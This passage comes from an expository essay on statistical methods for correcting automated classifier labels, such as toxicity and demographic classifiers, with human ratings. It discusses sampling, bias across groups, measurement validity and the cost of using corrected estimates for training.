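*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes having people label mainly the items on which the model is uncertain and relying on the model's predictions where it is confident. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several models with different costs, choosing which of them to run on each item.

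A simpler method may do nearly as well. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared methods on datasets in which every item had a human label. They revealed a few labels at a time and checked each estimate against the full set. Their reference method sorts the items into ten bins by automatic score and has people rate a random sample from each bin, in proportion to the bin's size. It then averages the human labels within each bin and combines those averages, weighted by bin size. The scores are used only to select items for rating and do not enter the estimate.

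Adding the best fixed correction to this lowered the mean squared error by 1.00% to 5.27% in the main tests, because sorting by score had already used most of the same information. Liu and colleagues also adapted an active method that guards against bad uncertainty estimates. It beat uniform sampling for 18 of 19 question-answering systems but beat the ten-bin method for only 4. When they used a pilot round of ratings to decide where to collect the rest, some estimates improved, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

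Liu and colleagues warn that sampling items by the model's uncertainty can increase error when the model is confident about items on which human labels vary. Toxicity classifiers are prone to this problem because they often give polite contempt a low score. If a contemptuous but polite reply has a 1 in 500 chance of being rated, most samples will miss it, and a sample that includes it will give it a weight of 500.

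Raters should also judge each output without seeing the classifier's label. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that when people label data with the help of an AI tool, the quality of their labels depends on their incentive to make an effort. If a rater simply accepts the classifier's label, the difference between the human and automated labels is 0, so the classifier appears to make no errors.

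### Results from uncorrected labels

The best evidence on uncorrected labels comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human labels and the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

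Baumann and colleagues average the two kinds of failure into an overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures make the labels look somewhat worse than they are, because errors were most common near the significance threshold, where a tiny change can alter whether a result counts as significant. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But high accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions, since some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 still had a risk above 50%.

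Corrections reduced false findings to about the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This seems to conflict with the claim in *PPI++* that a tuned correction always improves on human labels alone. Part of the reason may be that choosing the weight from only a few labels adds error, as Liu and colleagues note. This problem affects developers who report a share with its margin of error less than those who report only whether a difference is significant.

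Which outputs a model mislabels can affect an estimate more than how many it mislabels. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug whose true effect on side effects was 1.0. Labels from an annotator that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were about 94% accurate, but one missed more side effects among treated patients and the other missed more among untreated patients. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, respectively.

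Yang and Wang found the same problem in real data. In a trial of a reading program, the estimated effect on pupils' essays was 0.44 when people scored them, but between 0.19 and 0.35 when eight language models did. In a study of Russian state television, using some models reversed the original finding that coverage tended to credit officials with good economic news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) also warns that lenient models can make an online platform look safer than it is, and that switching models partway through a project can reverse its conclusion.

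Perspective can mislead researchers in the same way. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared its labels with human ones on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no such relationship. The paper also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers, and only one had corrected for misclassification.

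Published studies often include too little human validation to support a correction. Desai and colleagues found researchers who had checked a language model's labels against human labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts. If 2% of the posts were toxic, such a sample would contain about one toxic post. With 50 ratings instead of 400, the margin in the image example would grow from 2.8 to 7.4 points. In 16 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared the model's labels with those of another automated method, which provides no human labels to base a correction on. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reports that most people who evaluate AI systems either treat a language model's judgments as the truth or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

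### Conditions for a valid correction

The basic method assumes that the rated and unrated outputs come from the same distribution, so the sample must come from the model under test, with the same prompts and settings. Training can invalidate an old correction, as it can CLEAM's error rates, so the developer needs a new random sample after every round of training.

Every output must also have some chance of being rated. Dell and Rambachan warn against having people label only texts that contain certain keywords. If people rate only replies with swear words, the developer learns nothing about the classifier's errors on replies that are polite but contemptuous. Letting raters skip disturbing pictures, as Rastogi and colleagues did, can similarly bias the correction.

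The developer should not use the same ratings both to improve the classifier and to measure its errors, because the classifier will look more accurate on ratings it was trained on. Egami and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data into parts and correcting each part with a model trained on the others.

Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each group. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users write in African American English, and the classifier wrongly flags 6% of the replies to them but makes no other mistakes. The correction for all users together is −0.6 points. Applying it to both groups' toxicity rates leaves the false gap of 6 points unchanged. A random sample of 400 replies would include only about 40 to these users, so their correction would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Rating 400 replies to these users would reduce it to about 2.3 points. The developer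 can rate extra replies to a small group and still get a correct overall toxicity rate by weighting each group by its share of all replies.

### The question the raters answered

The correction moves the estimate toward the answer that people would have given if they had rated every output. It accounts for the classifier's errors but cannot determine which people should have rated the outputs or what they should have been asked. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Proxy Presumption* that methods like that of Egami and colleagues typically take the validity of the measurement for granted. Dell and Rambachan state explicitly that their framework takes the definition as given, even if it is a highly flawed version of the concept.

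Two teams that disagree about whether friendly swearing is toxic could report toxicity rates 10 points apart, each with a margin of error of only 2 or 3 points if they collect enough ratings. Each rate would be correct under that team's definition. Two pools of raters who judge the same replies differently could produce a similar gap, because the margin of error does not account for the choice of pool. Careless ratings also affect the corrected estimate, and Dell and Rambachan caution that labels with arbitrary errors cannot correct a model's arbitrary errors.

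The correction can still help when a classifier lacks the right categories. If a race classifier has no Latino category but the human raters do, the classifier's measured Latino share is 0%, and the whole estimate comes from the human sample. The automated labels don't make that estimate more precise, but the results now include Latino people.

### A check or a training signal

Corrected estimates are hard to use for training because each one describes a whole set of outputs. Shen and colleagues' method needs a target for each picture, and reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each reply. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant for tasks that require individual labels, and a value like −89.1 could not be used as one.

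A developer could in principle still use such values as rewards, because they are right on average and reinforcement learning averages over many replies. But the few replies that people had rated would dominate each update, and every round would need new ratings. At the 45 cents per rating that Rastogi and colleagues paid, 400 ratings cost $180. Checking 50 versions of a generator with 400 ratings each would cost $9,000, which is affordable, but collecting that many for each of 1,000 training rounds would cost $180,000.

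Adjusting the training target takes much less work than retraining the classifier. Suppose the classifier reports 50% women when people see 53%. To reach 50% by human ratings, the developer could train the generator until the classifier reports about 47%. This works only if training leaves the classifier's errors unchanged. It also does not identify the mislabeled pictures, so the generator can still be rewarded for drawing a man whom the classifier labels as a woman. Retraining the classifier on the human ratings targets those errors directly, but the developer needs new ratings to check the result.

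A check becomes a weak training signal if the developer uses it to choose the best-scoring version. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot all have a true toxicity rate of 2%, and each estimate has a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates would typically be about 0.8% by chance. The developer can avoid reporting a lucky result by having people rate a new sample of the chosen version's replies.
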